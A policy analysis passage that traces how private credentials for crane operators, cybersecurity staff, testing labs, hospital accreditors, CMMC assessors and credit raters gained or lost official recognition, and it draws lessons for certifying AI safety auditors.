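Crane operators followed a route closer to the one AI certifiers hope for, in which a regulator makes a private exam compulsory. The construction industry set up the National Commission for the Certification of Crane Operators (NCCCO), a non-profit, in 1995. Candidates take a written exam and a practical test in a crane. At the time, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety agency, required only that machinery operators be "qualified by training or experience".

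Some employers used the certificate voluntarily. In 1999 OSHA signed an agreement with NCCCO that accepted the certificate as one way to show that an operator was competent, though employers could still use others. The certificate had become sufficient, in the sense used earlier, within about four years.

Making certification compulsory took far longer. OSHA's *Cranes and Derricks in Construction* (2018) reports that deaths and injuries continued for decades under rules from 1979, until the industry asked for stricter ones. In 2003 the agency convened a committee of employers, crane makers, unions, insurers and others to negotiate a draft. The committee met 11 times in a year and concluded that crane safety would not improve significantly without tests verified by accredited third parties. It called a verified testing process "essential" in a passage quoted in Littler's *OSHA finalizes rule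 crane operator qualification and certification*.

An NCCCO board member sat on that committee, so the certifier had a say in a proposal that would shape its own market. But employers, who would have to pay for the certificates, and insurers, who would have to pay for accidents, also supported the proposal. Their support is better evidence of the certificate's value than NCCCO's.

Accidents probably explain only part of the rule's timing. Two crane collapses in New York City killed nine people in the spring of 2008, and OSHA published its proposal that October. The committee had finished its draft four years earlier, so the collapses may have sped up the rule but did not start it.

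The rule took effect in November 2010 and gave employers four years to comply. They could use operators with a certificate from an accredited tester, a pass in the employer's own independently audited programme, a qualification from the US military, or a state or local licence that met minimum requirements. Among the civilian options, the accredited tester's certificate had the advantage that operators could take it from job to job. OSHA made certification compulsory but did not require any one certifier's exam, and NCCCO had competition. Crane Hot Line's *OSHA Issues Final Rule on Crane Operator Certification* (2018) names the Crane Institute as another accredited certifier.

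NCCCO's *An Employer's Guide to the OSHA Final Rule* (2018) acknowledges that no certifier can write an exam for every machine. Where no exam exists for a type of crane, OSHA accepts a certificate for the most similar type. A regulator of AI auditors would need a similar rule, because new kinds of systems will appear before there are exams on them. The rule would be riskier for AI than for cranes, because the methods for testing autonomous agents may overlap little with those for chatbots.

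OSHA then postponed the deadline twice, from 2014 to 2017 and then to 2018, largely because the rule required certificates to state the crane's lifting capacity as well as its type. Someone who passed the test in a small mobile crane would have needed another certificate to operate a larger one. No one had opposed this requirement when the agency consulted on it. After the rule came out, two accredited testers that certified by type alone said that the change would disrupt their programmes without making anyone safer, and other companies and unions agreed.

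They also noticed that employers' duty to check operators' competence would lapse on the day certification became compulsory. OSHA spoke to employers between 2013 and 2015, and all of them wanted to keep checking. Some compared the certificate to a learner's permit. The operators' union listed skills that the practical test left out, such as judging the wind, working near power lines and lifting loads the operator cannot see. OSHA also cited an accident in which the operator was certified for that type of crane, but its controls differed greatly from those he knew.

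The 2018 revision let operators be certified by type alone and made the employer's evaluation a permanent requirement. OSHA estimated that evaluations, paperwork and extra training would cost $1.6 million a year for about 117,000 operators, or $14 each. Dropping the requirement to certify by capacity would save a one-off $25.7 million, or about $219 each. The cost of the evaluations looks low partly because most employers were already doing them.

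Certification became compulsory on 10 November 2018, as NCCCO told operators the day before in *Final Rule on OSHA Crane Operator Certification Published* (2018). That was 23 years after NCCCO began and 15 years after the negotiations. OSHA's estimate of savings assumed that "a very large number of operators" would otherwise have needed an additional certificate, so many had apparently got their first one before the deadline. This fits the prediction that a credible mandate raises take-up in advance, but it does not show whether certified operators had fewer accidents.

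A construction company can test a crane operator with a trial task, and it wants to catch a careless one because a falling load could kill its own workers. An AI developer can test an auditor in much the same way, but it may be content with one who misses problems. If regulators want a second check on certified AI auditors, they may need someone other than the developer to do it.

### The US Defense Department's lists

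The US Defense Department recognised private cybersecurity certificates without a new law, because it employed or paid the people concerned. The best-known certificate, the Certified Information Systems Security Professional (CISSP), dates from 1994. The non-profit that issues it, now called ISC2, had spent ten years building up its use among private employers before the department acted. CompTIA, a trade association, had offered its entry-level Security+ exam since 2002.

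The US Department of Defense issued Directive 8570 in 2004 and a manual to carry it out in 2005. The manual divided security jobs into categories and levels and listed the certificates the department would accept for each. Military staff, civilian employees and contractors in these jobs all had to hold one, and new employees generally had six months to get it. The department wanted a common minimum standard across a large workforce and did not claim that a listed certificate proved someone could do a particular job. Many staff also had to complete on-the-job training and qualify on the specific systems they used.

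The department required issuers to be accredited under ISO/IEC 17024, the standard for certifiers of persons described earlier, and let them compete rather than writing the exams itself or choosing a single supplier. Accreditation changed at least one product, CompTIA's Security+. CompTIA had sold it as a certificate for life, but certificates issued from 2011 expired after three years unless the holder renewed them. CompTIA linked this change to the accreditation standard.

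This is probably the most useful American precedent for AI certifiers. A public body that lacks the expertise to judge an exam can require accreditation and keep its list of accepted certifications open. But a multiple-choice test can be accredited and still be poor evidence that someone who passes it can stop an intruder.

Directive 8140, first issued in 2015, gradually replaced 8570. Under the 2023 manual, people can meet the basic requirement for many jobs with a suitable degree or training course instead of a certificate. Their supervisors must then confirm that they can do the job in practice. On the scale of recognition, private certificates fell from required to sufficient for part of the qualification. If employers wanted certificates only to satisfy the old directive, demand should now fall, unless contracts still copy the old list. It is too early to tell whether it has, because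 the department's deadlines for the new system ran into 2025 and 2026.

### British penetration testers

Penetration testers try to break into a client's computer systems, with permission, to find weaknesses before criminals do. Their work is more like frontier model testing than an accountant's is, because both kinds of tester look for hidden faults in a system.

In Britain the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), a government agency, runs a scheme called CHECK that approves companies to test the systems of government departments and other public bodies. According to CREST's *CHECK Team Leader and Member requirements are changing*, the scheme required testers to pass exams from CREST or another examiner, The Cyber Scheme, and previously accepted Tigerscheme's as well. CREST is a non-profit that testing firms founded in 2006. Private exams therefore gained official weight through government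 purchasing, without a statute.

CREST's exams kept that status even after "cheat sheets" for them appeared online in 2020. Muncaster, in *CREST Concludes Investigation and Responds to NCC Group Exam Leak Scandal*, attributed the leak to employees of NCC Group, a large testing company and CREST member, but PortSwigger's *Security consulting firm insists no student gained an unfair advantage* reported that nobody had established who posted the files. After a year's investigation, CREST concluded that breaches had occurred on two occasions between 2012 and 2014. NCC Group (2021), which had an interest in that finding, stressed that the investigators found no evidence of an unfair advantage for any of its candidates.

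CREST revised the material, and CHECK continued to accept its exams. This fits the prediction that a recognised certifier will lose little business after a visible failure until the public body acts. The support is weak, because the known breaches were old by then and the NCSC may have had good reason to keep accepting the exams.

The UK government meanwhile worried that employers could not compare the many cybersecurity qualifications on offer, and in 2018 it proposed a single professional council. *Government Response to Consultation on Developing the Cyber Security Profession* (2018) reports that almost 70% of respondents liked the model, but 41% doubted that it could support itself without public money by 2021. A consortium of professional and certification bodies set up the UK Cyber Security Council, which opened in 2021 and received a Royal Charter the following year. The government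 paid for the council's first four years.

In 2022 the UK government asked whether Parliament should make the Council the profession's legal standard-setter. Of the 629 people and organisations that answered, 55% said no. *Embedding standards and pathways across the cyber profession by 2025* (2022) reports that 54% of organisations were in favour, but 57% of individuals were against. Individuals would have had to meet the new requirements, and some respondents feared extra fees. The organisations included employers who would find a common standard useful, but also certifiers with a commercial interest in the outcome. The government decided not to regulate and said it might reconsider if too few people adopted the Council's titles.

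Take-up began slowly, with just over 100 people registered by October 2023, after pilots in two specialisms (mhill, 2023, *UK Cyber Security Council announces first cohort of chartered cybersecurity practitioners*). In its *Statement from HM Government on the adoption of UK Cyber Security Council* (2024), the UK government then promised to let government buyers ask for staff with Council titles, and regulators of critical infrastructure agreed to promote the standards.

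The titles became compulsory for CHECK work soon afterwards. NCSC's *Assured CHECK Scheme Standard* (2024) replaced the approved exams with Council titles in security testing, at Principal level for team leaders and the lower Practitioner level for other testers. Leaders had until 31 March 2025 to obtain their titles, and other testers until 31 March 2026, or they would lose the right to work in the scheme. The Council also offered to pay for existing leaders' registration, so early take-up is a poor measure of how much testers valued the title.

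Private exams remained part of qualifying for a public title, as they did in accountancy. The NCSC judged that existing exams covered most of the technical requirements, so the Council's process assesses mainly non-technical skills. CREST tells its candidates that title holders must still pass a recognised technical exam every three years. It also invites testers to apply for the new titles through its website and offers its members a discount.

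The NCSC requires more than titles. A CHECK company must secure its own network, get its testers security clearance and assemble a team with the right mix of skills for each system it tests. Its client contracts must also let it give the NCSC a copy of each report. The agency can therefore look for shallow testing across many jobs, which no single client could do. The agencies in California and Illinois could check AI auditors in a similar way by comparing the reports they receive, though Illinois will get only redacted ones.

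Supporters of the titles returned to Parliament in January 2026. Written evidence in the name of the UK Cyber Security Council proposed adding the titles to 12 clauses of the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which covers companies that run or supply essential services. The evidence described this as a benchmark that would not require anyone to follow a single certification route. But one amendment would oblige companies that manage other firms' IT to "ensure" that risk work went to staff who had shown competence "with regard to" the titles, and a cautious company would probably read that as a requirement to hold one. The covering letter came from the address of The Cyber Scheme, whose exams count towards the titles.

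A proposed House of Lords amendment went further. Under its text in the UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, "the Council" would accredit qualifications and audit whether regulated companies had access to certified staff. According to NCC Group's *Expert commentary what the cyber security resilience bill means for organisations today*, ministers offered a weaker measure, which was to set expectations for regulators to encourage a more professional workforce. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November 2026, as Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reported.

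Meanwhile, the government has continued to act as an employer. Its new cyber profession matches civil service jobs to the Practitioner, Principal and Chartered titles, as Dakin (2026) explained in *A new cyber profession for government*. In April 2026 the Council added an Associate title for people seeking their first job in the field. Applicants can get this title faster if they already hold certain private certificates, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Cyber Security Council Launches Associate Cyber Security Profession*.

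### What came before recognition

| Credential | Private start | First official weight | When it became compulsory, and for what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountants' certificates | 1880s | 1896, through a new state title | State by state, for the work reserved to licence holders |
| Crane operators' certificates | 1995 | 1999, through an agreement with OSHA | 2018, for most construction cranes, with alternatives |
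| American cybersecurity certificates | 1994 (CISSP) | 2004–05 | Phased in from 2005, for listed Defense Department jobs |
| British penetration testing exams | 2006 (CREST) | Acceptance for CHECK | Throughout for CHECK work, and since 2025–26 as part of a Council title |

Disasters played a part in two of these histories. Crane deaths went on for years before the industry agreed that operators needed tests. Enron's collapse came more than a century after the first CPA law and led to oversight of firms rather than a new certificate for individuals. The Defense Department and the NCSC acted without any disaster comparable to Enron's collapse.

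A large public buyer made recognition much faster. The Defense Department could require certificates by changing its own personnel rules, and the NCSC could do so by editing a standard. OSHA, which had to regulate private employers, went through a negotiated draft, two public consultations and two postponements. AI auditors have no such buyer yet. Illinois makes developers buy audits but does not commission them itself. A government that paid for audits of the AI systems it uses could ask for a certificate in the tender, as British departments can now ask for Council titles.

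An agreed account of the work also helped. Crane certifiers could draw on published standards for operating each main type of crane, and the UK Cyber Security Council based its 16 specialisms on an existing Cyber Security Body of Knowledge. Agreement did not have to be complete. The crane industry argued for most of a decade about how finely to divide certificates by lifting capacity, but most people accepted the core content, whereas AI auditors still disagree about the core of their work.

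Officials faced with competing private credentials may create their own instead of picking one. Singapore's cyber security agency plans to test its own accreditation framework from 2027 because the many different certificates make it hard for employers to assess people, according to The Straits Times' *Business judgement, AI proficiency key as cyber defender roles evolve*. New York's legislature likewise created a title that belonged to neither accounting society. If half a dozen AI audit certificates are still competing when a government takes an interest, it may also decide to create its own.

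### Credentials that missed recognition

These histories cover only credentials that succeeded, so they are poor evidence of what causes success. Most dangerous trades have accidents, for example, so accidents would appear in these histories even if they did nothing to help credentials win recognition. Failed schemes also leave fewer records. CDEI noted that certification schemes in fields such as cybersecurity and sustainability had come and gone, but its interviews do not show how many disappeared for lack of official support.

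American financial planners are a partial comparison. From 2008, the Certified Financial Planner Board of Standards, a private non-profit, and two planners' associations campaigned for a federal body to set standards for anyone calling themselves a financial planner. Congress left the idea out of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 and ordered a study. In 2011 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, concluded that existing regulators already covered most of what planners did and that an extra layer of regulation did not seem warranted.

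The planners' certificate grew anyway, from about 60,000 holders at the time to more than 100,000 by 2024. The board advertised it directly to the public, which may have created some of the demand that a law would have. This is the clearest sign in these histories that a personal credential can succeed after a legislature turns it down. The certificate did have some legal recognition, because most states excuse its holders from an exam that investment advisers otherwise have to pass. The comparison with AI safety auditors is also limited, because planners sell to millions of households and auditors sell to a few developers.

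Software engineers had the opposite experience. In 2013 the association of American engineering licensing boards introduced an exam that led to a full state licence in software engineering. Only 81 people had taken the exam when the association announced it would end, and the last sitting was in 2019. People could do almost any software job without the licence, and employers rarely asked for it. An AI audit certificate could fail in the same way if a state accepted it but clients did not have to hire auditors who held it.

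## How privately run certifying bodies fared once governments relied on them

Governments have relied on private bodies to test electrical equipment, inspect hospitals, check defence contractors' networks and police children's websites. These bodies approve products and organisations rather than people. Recognition brought them the most business where another rule already required some kind of approval, but few companies sought certification when the law offered only a modest advantage for it. Governments have also withdrawn recognition, sometimes for reasons unrelated to the quality of the certifier's work.

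| Scheme | What the private body approves | Legal value of the approval | Does the law make anyone get approval? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised testing laboratories | Workplace equipment | Makes the equipment acceptable to OSHA | Yes, for many types of equipment | Wide use |
| Joint Commission | Hospitals | Counts as meeting most Medicare conditions | Yes, but a state inspection also works | Wide use, though its special status ended in 2010 |
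| GDPR certification | Ways of handling personal data | One element in showing compliance | No | Little use |
| US accredited food certification | Foreign food producers | Helps importers join a fast lane at the border | Only if the agency demands it for a risky food | Little use |
| CMMC | Defence contractors' networks | Eligibility for some contracts | It was due to from November 2026 | About 2,000 certificates, then a suspension |
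| Children's privacy programmes | Websites and apps | Counts as complying with the federal rule | No, companies can comply directly | One programme disciplined, another removed |

### Testing laboratories and hospitals

The Underwriters Laboratories label won trust long before any federal rule backed it, with some help from city inspectors. As American cities adopted electrical codes, their inspectors commonly took a listing from the laboratory as a sign that equipment was safe to install.

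In 1971 OSHA adopted many existing industry standards as its first rules. Some required approval by a nationally recognised laboratory and gave Underwriters Laboratories and Factory Mutual, both of which had roots in insurance, as examples. OSHA had no working procedure for recognising other laboratories. MET Laboratories, a smaller competitor, went to court, and in 1988 OSHA issued the rule that still governs recognition, 29 CFR 1910.7.

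Under that rule, a laboratory must show that it has the staff and equipment for each test standard it wants to use. It must also inspect factories to check that the goods on sale match the sample it tested. It must be "completely independent" of the companies that make, sell or use the equipment it tests. OSHA examines the laboratory and recognises it for five years at a time. The two incumbents received temporary recognition and then had to qualify like their competitors. About twenty laboratories now take part.

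The manufacturer still chooses and pays the laboratory. But OSHA requires employers to use approved equipment, so manufacturers need a laboratory's approval, and Underwriters Laboratories' testing business grew large enough to list on the New York Stock Exchange in 2024. This arrangement probably works better for heaters than it would for frontier models, because laboratories test heaters against detailed published standards, and investigators can often trace the fault if an approved heater catches fire.

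Hospitals had a similar private inspector before the government needed one. Medical and hospital associations founded the Joint Commission in 1951, taking over an inspection programme that surgeons had run since 1918. In 1965 Congress created Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people, and officials had about a year to decide which of thousands of hospitals could join. Section 1865 of the Social Security Act let them treat a hospital accredited by the Joint Commission as meeting nearly all of Medicare's conditions. (Hospitals call this accreditation, but it is certification in the terms used here.) The original law also stopped officials from setting most conditions higher than the Commission's own.

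Medicare required hospitals to have some form of approval, and the Commission's accreditation was sufficient but never compulsory. A hospital could instead qualify through a free state inspection. Most hospitals paid for accreditation anyway, partly because many states and private insurers also accepted it.

Congress took back control in stages. In 1972 it let officials set stricter conditions than the Commission's and send state inspectors to a sample of accredited hospitals. In 2004 the Government Accountability Office reported that the Commission had missed most of the serious deficiencies that state inspectors found in the sampled hospitals. Officials could withdraw approval from other hospital accreditors, but only Congress could change the Commission's status, which was set by statute.

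In 2008, Congress required the Joint Commission to get approval from the agency that runs Medicare, as its competitors already did, starting in July 2010. The Commission applied in time, won approval and remained the largest hospital accreditor. The reform made it answerable to officials without disrupting the hospitals that relied on it. The agency still worried about conflicts of interest, and in 2024 it proposed limits on accreditors selling consulting services to the hospitals they inspect.

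### Certificates that few companies wanted

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) included certification from the start. Article 42 requires member states, regulators and the European Commission to encourage certificates showing that a company handles personal data lawfully. Under Article 43, a data protection regulator, a national accreditation body or both must accredit the certifiers. A certificate lasts up to three years and an accreditation up to five, and both are renewable.

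The GDPR took effect in May 2018, but certification had hardly begun four years later. Luxembourg adopted the first national scheme in May 2022, and that October European regulators approved Europrivacy, the first scheme valid across the EU. Each scheme's criteria needed regulatory approval, and its certifiers needed accreditation. By the time companies could apply, they had built their compliance programmes and found other ways to reassure customers, such as ISO/IEC 27001 information security certificates.

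GDPR certification was delayed, and it also has little legal benefit. Under Article 42, certification is voluntary and "does not reduce the responsibility" of the company, so a certified company can still be in breach and be fined. Other provisions let a company use a certificate as "an element" in demonstrating compliance and require regulators to take it into account when they decide on a fine. A certificate can also support transfers of data outside the EU, but companies could already use standard contract clauses for that without hiring a certifier.

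California's SB 813 offers developers a similarly modest benefit in court. Experience with the GDPR suggests that this benefit alone will persuade few developers to pay for audits. The comparison is imperfect because a developer facing a lawsuit over a catastrophe has more at stake than most companies facing a privacy fine.

A US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) program failed even more clearly for lack of demand. The Food Safety Modernization Act of 2011 required the agency to set up a system in which accreditors would approve private certifiers, who would then audit food producers abroad. The FDA issued the main rule in 2015 and opened the system in 2018. On paper, the system had a complete chain of accreditation with a federal agency at the top.

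Producers had only two reasons to buy these certificates. The first was a voluntary programme that speeds food through the border. Importers needed certified suppliers to qualify, but they also had to pay an annual fee and meet other conditions, and few joined. The second was that the FDA could demand certification for a food it considered risky, but it seems to have hardly used this power.

A separate rule required importers to verify that their foreign suppliers were safe, often through an audit, but it accepted audits by any qualified auditor, including those outside the accredited system. Large retailers were already asking suppliers for private food safety certificates. Walmart began requiring them of many suppliers in 2008. A producer that already had one would have gained little by paying for a second audit.

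The official audit also carried more risk for the producer. By law, accredited auditors had to notify the FDA immediately if they found a condition that could seriously endanger public health. That duty probably made the certificate more valuable to the public but less attractive to the company paying for it. A regulator that wants AI auditors to report dangerous findings may face the same problem, unless every auditor a developer could hire has the same duty.

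Recognition did little to increase demand for certification in either case because companies could meet their legal duties without it. The food case also shows that private buyers can create demand, since Walmart's suppliers had to get certified or risk losing its business.

### Defence contractors and a mandate that came late

The US Defense Department's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) is the closest of these schemes to AI auditing, because people built a private certification business before the law required anyone to use it. Contractors with sensitive but unclassified information already had to follow federal security standards, but the department mostly took their word that they did. *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base* (2026), from the Washington research institute CSIS, reports that the department's inspector general examined 10 research contractors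 in 2022 and found all of them in violation.

GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026) describes three levels of checking. At level 1, contractors with less sensitive information assess themselves every year against 15 requirements. At level 2, contractors with sensitive defence information must hire a private firm every three years to assess them against 110 requirements. At level 3, government assessors check the most sensitive cases.

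A private non-profit now called The Cyber AB accredits the assessment firms and has no competitors. ISACA, which also issues one of the AI audit certificates described earlier, runs the organisation that certifies the individual assessors.

The Cyber AB drew criticism within months of its founding. In September 2020, it offered the industry it was supposed to oversee sponsorship packages costing up to $500,000, then withdrew the offer after critics accused it of selling influence. Its chairman left the board the same month. People also complained that some board members worked for companies that could profit from the scheme. In November, the department signed a contract that gave The Cyber AB a formal role but no money, so it continued to depend on fees from the people and firms it approved.

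Contractors objected to the cost and complexity of the first version, and the department announced a simpler one in November 2021. The rule establishing the programme took effect only in December 2024, and the rule putting it into contracts followed on 10 November 2025, more than five years after The Cyber AB's founding. At first, contractors could assess themselves, and the department planned to start requiring private assessments widely a year later.

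Assessment firms had to prepare without knowing when customers would arrive, during what the Cyber AB (2026) called "a protracted three-year federal rulemaking pause". It told the department that about 80% of the firms were small businesses and that, unlike contractors, the firms could not charge the cost of their own security checks to defence contracts. Large firms could afford to wait, but a specialist firm with five employees might have run out of money.

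Recognition did not guarantee careful vetting either. The Defense Department's inspector general reported in January 2025 that some firms had received authorisation without proof that they met all 12 requirements. It recommended that The Cyber AB check employment records to confirm that assessors and quality managers worked for the firms that listed them, which is among the easiest things for an accreditor to verify. It also recommended that firms with uncertified quality managers lose their authorisation until they could show that their quality managers were certified.

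### Too few assessors, then no mandate

The approaching mandate drew more people into becoming certified assessors. CSIS counted 92 assessment firms and 633 certified assessors in late 2025. By August 2026, The Cyber AB reported more than 110 firms and more than 1,100 assessors. The number of assessors had grown by over 70% in less than a year, as the theory predicts when people expect a mandate.

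That workforce was still small for the task. The department expected roughly 80,000 companies to need a private assessment, according to *Pentagon Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements for Defense Contractors* (Poireault, 2026). If each company needs one every three years, 110 firms would have to do about 240 each a year, or nearly one every working day. In May 2026, experts quoted in *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) wanted thousands of assessors so that waits would be shorter and fees lower.

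Some companies in the CMMC business denied that there was a shortage of assessors. Summit 7's *There Are Enough CMMC Assessors, Contractors Just Aren’t Ready* (2026) argued that too few contractors had prepared their networks for assessment. It reported 279 new certificates in June, a record, for a total of 1,717, and estimated that assessors could have issued more than 2,900. Summit 7 may be right about the first half of 2026, but there would probably have been too few assessors if most contractors had been ready. At June's pace, certifying 80,000 companies once would take about 24 years.

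GAO found that the department had no documented plan for a shortage of assessors. Officials said leaders could waive the requirement, but GAO warned that frequent waivers could undermine the programme. A regulator that requires certified AI auditors could face a similar shortage and have to choose between delaying model releases and letting uncertified people do the audits.

On 13 July 2026, the department suspended the requirement for private assessments, less than four months before it was due to begin. The main reason was cost. Suppliers had complained of compliance costs in the hundreds of thousands of dollars and long waits for audits, according to CNA's *Pentagon pauses cyber audit rule blamed for supplier exits* (2026). The department asked for comments, and many came from contractors who would have had to pay to comply. SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback*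 (2026) reported more than 1,100 responses, over half of them in favour of the pause.

The assessor's fee was a small part of the cost. CSIS cites the department's estimate that a small company would spend about $102,000 on its first level 2 assessment, including roughly $31,000 for the assessor. The federal Small Business Administration put the total cost at up to $594,000, because many companies would also have to fix their networks. Contractors had been required to make most of those fixes since 2017, but they blamed the mandate for the cost when it forced them to do the work. AI developers might likewise blame an audit requirement for the cost of safety work they had promised but not done.

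A large public buyer can withdraw recognition as quickly as it grants it. A memo of 3 September told Defense Department contracting officers to remove requirements for private assessments. MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking* reports that the mandate was still on hold when small contractors testified to Congress on 18 November. One witness, who heads a company with five employees, said he had been quoted just under $200,000 for preparation, repairs and the assessment. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reports that the department's task force had by then outlined short- and medium-term changes. The same witness said the task force saw clearer labelling of sensitive information as the most promising way to reduce the number of companies facing these costs.

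Demand for the certificates did not collapse immediately. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* (2026) describes a summer survey in which 78% of respondents said they had a level 2 certificate or were still working towards one. About 22% had delayed or slowed their efforts. Redspin, which ran the survey, sells these assessments, and its respondents may have been unusually committed to them.

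Part of the continuing demand probably comes from large contractors. Before the suspension, many had asked their subcontractors for level 2 certification, sometimes for work that did not involve sensitive information. In Redspin's survey, only 23% of these large contractors said they were relaxing the requirement, and another 40% were undecided. A requirement copied into private contracts may remain after the public rule is gone, as Partnoy warned about credit ratings. It is too early to say whether demand would continue after a permanent repeal, since many companies may expect the mandate to return.

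The assessment firms are less confident. The Cyber AB warned that they could not endure another long wait unless the department allowed assessments to continue and preserved the value of existing certificates. The Cyber AB has an interest in saying so, but the risk is real. If assessors leave for other work, the department could have fewer of them when it revives the mandate than when it suspended it.

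### Children's privacy programmes

Under the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998, a website that follows guidelines approved by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is deemed to comply with the FTC's rule on collecting data from children under 13. This is a stronger benefit than the GDPR offers companies. Private programmes write the guidelines, check that their members follow them and discipline those that don't. Before approving a programme, the FTC must find that it protects children at least as well as the federal rule and has an effective way of checking its members. Companies may also comply without joining a programme.

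TRUSTe, which sold privacy seals to thousands of websites, won FTC approval for its children's programme in 2001. It told the public that it rechecked every company with a seal each year. In 2014 the FTC alleged that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 of these checks between 2006 and 2013. The allegation covered its privacy seals generally, not just the children's programme. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000, keep fuller records and give the FTC more information each year about its work on children's privacy.

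TRUSTe kept its place on the list of approved programmes. It had been missing checks for about six years, apparently without losing official recognition, which fits the prediction that a recognised certifier can survive poor work for a long time. Website visitors could see the seal but could not tell whether anyone had rechecked the site that year.

The FTC went further with Aristotle International, whose programme it had approved in 2012. In 2021, FTC staff warned Aristotle that it might not have monitored its members well enough. Aristotle failed to satisfy them and withdrew. That August, the FTC removed Aristotle from its list of approved programmes, the first time it had removed one, and said that companies could no longer rely on Aristotle's approval for legal protection.

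The certifier's failure therefore burdened its members too, since they had to join another programme or prove their own compliance. That prospect might encourage companies to choose a strict certifier, but only if they can tell that a lenient one risks removal. It might also make the regulator reluctant to remove a certifier, because doing so would disrupt innocent companies along with careless ones. Congress avoided that problem with the Joint Commission by giving two years' notice, but a regulator could hardly wait that long if it found that an AI auditor was passing dangerous models.

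The FTC has since tried to make poor checking easier to detect. Rule changes published in 2025 require approved programmes to disclose their members publicly and report more to the Commission. California's agency could ask for similar information from the AI auditors it designates as IVOs. It will also have to decide what happens to a developer that relied on an IVO's audit if it later revokes that IVO's designation.

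### When governments do the checking themselves

Withdrawing recognition from a bad certifier helps only if someone discovers its poor work. Poor checks of dangerous AI models may take so long to discover that it is safer for a public body to do some of the checking itself. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, looked for guidance in nine auditing regimes, most of them American, which cover aircraft, radio devices, medical software, large online platforms, company accounts, financial securities, and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants, power grids and government contractors.

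The paper divides an audit into developing the test, collecting the evidence and judging it. For each industry, it examines how far public bodies take part in each step. It compares their involvement with the severity and uncertainty of the risks, the cost of verifying a company's claims, and the sensitivity of the information that auditors see. It also considers whether a few companies dominate the market. The measures are rough. For example, the paper gauges the uncertainty of a risk partly by the length of international standards and the share still under development.

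Public bodies were more involved where these factors were high. In aviation, they played a large part in all three steps. For the security of radio devices, private auditors collected and judged the evidence, while public bodies assessed the auditors. CMMC's design follows the same pattern, with self-assessment for the least sensitive information, private firms for most of the rest, and government assessors for the most sensitive.

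From this, Stein and colleagues derive a three-step rule for deciding who should audit. Officials first ask how critical the audit is, which depends on how severe and uncertain the risks are, how sensitive the information is and how hard the company's claims are to verify. If the audit is less critical, they ask who has the staff, skill and access to do it, or could build them most efficiently. They then assign each part to a suitable auditor.

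For AI, the paper recommends that public bodies take a direct part in the most safety-critical tests, especially those that need access to a model's internal workings. Private auditors, under public oversight, could audit governance and security and run tests that only involve prompting a model and studying its answers. Officials, rather than the developer, might choose the auditor from a pool of firms based on expertise. A large jurisdiction might need hundreds of public employees for the work.

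The evidence for this division is weaker than the recommendation might suggest. The researchers compared only nine cases, chosen from critical industries with rapid innovation. They acknowledge that they did not measure how effective the audits were. Instead, they assume that a regime works well when the auditor's characteristics suit the industry's risks, so the comparison shows what governments tend to do but not whether it improves safety.

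Government involvement in certification can mean less than it appears to, because an agency with final authority may still depend on the company for most of what it knows. The Federal Aviation Administration, for example, delegates much of the detailed checking of new aircraft to the manufacturers' own employees. It certified the Boeing 737 MAX, and two of these aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

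The argument about sensitive information is more persuasive for frontier AI. A developer may reasonably refuse to let a small private firm examine a model's internal workings if a leak would help competitors or criminals. Government testers can have security clearances, and their income doesn't depend on the developer hiring them again. But a government that wants developers to succeed for economic or military reasons also has a conflict of interest, and private auditors could provide a check on it.

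If governments follow this advice, private certificates will have a smaller market than their issuers might hope. A public body would hire and train its own testers for the most dangerous capabilities, as the Defense Department does at CMMC's top level. Certificates would matter mainly for private audits of governance and security, the areas existing exams come closest to testing.

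## Studies that measure what recognition and auditor incentives do

No regulator has yet required or relied on an AI audit certificate, so nobody can measure the effects of doing so. Researchers have measured similar effects among credit raters, websites, hospitals, home repair workers and pollution auditors. Official recognition made one credit rater's existing opinions worth more money. But in the only randomised experiment among these studies, officially approved auditors often reported falsely until the researchers changed how they were assigned, paid and checked.

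### What recognition added to an unchanged opinion

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay. In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) began letting brokers hold less capital against bonds with high ratings from a "nationally recognized statistical rating organization". SEC staff recognised Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch by letter, without published criteria. Other regulators then used the same list in their own rules. Private lenders also wrote these agencies' ratings into loan contracts, according to the Mercatus Center's *An Economic Analysis of the SEC's Nationally Recognized Statistical Rating Organization (NRSRO)*.

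A new rating agency had trouble getting recognised. SEC staff looked mainly at whether investors nationwide already relied on its ratings, but many investors had little use for ratings that didn't count under the rules. By the end of 2000, mergers had left only three recognised agencies.

In February 2003 the SEC recognised a fourth credit rating agency, Dominion Bond Rating Service (DBRS), a Canadian firm that had been rating bonds since 1976. Kisgen and Strahan (2010) used that decision in *Do Regulations Based on Credit Ratings Affect a Firm's Cost of Capital?* to separate the value of regulatory recognition from the value of the information in the ratings.

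Suppose DBRS rates a company's bonds just above the investment-grade cutoff, below which many rules restrict who may hold a bond, while the other agencies rate them just below it. In January 2003, an insurer could read DBRS's rating but couldn't use it to satisfy an American rule. By March, the SEC had recognized DBRS and the insurer could use the rating for that purpose. The SEC's decision gave DBRS's analysts no new information about the company, so if investors then accepted a lower yield on its bonds than on similar ones, the likely reason was the rating's new legal status.

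Kisgen and Strahan compared changes in yields across bonds that DBRS rated higher or lower than the other recognised agencies did. Comparing bonds with each other removes the effect of anything that moved the whole market, such as a change in interest rates. After DBRS was recognised, yields moved in the direction that its rating implied. Each notch higher in DBRS's rating was associated with a fall of 0.39 percentage points in the company's cost of borrowing, which would save $390,000 a year on $100 million of debt.

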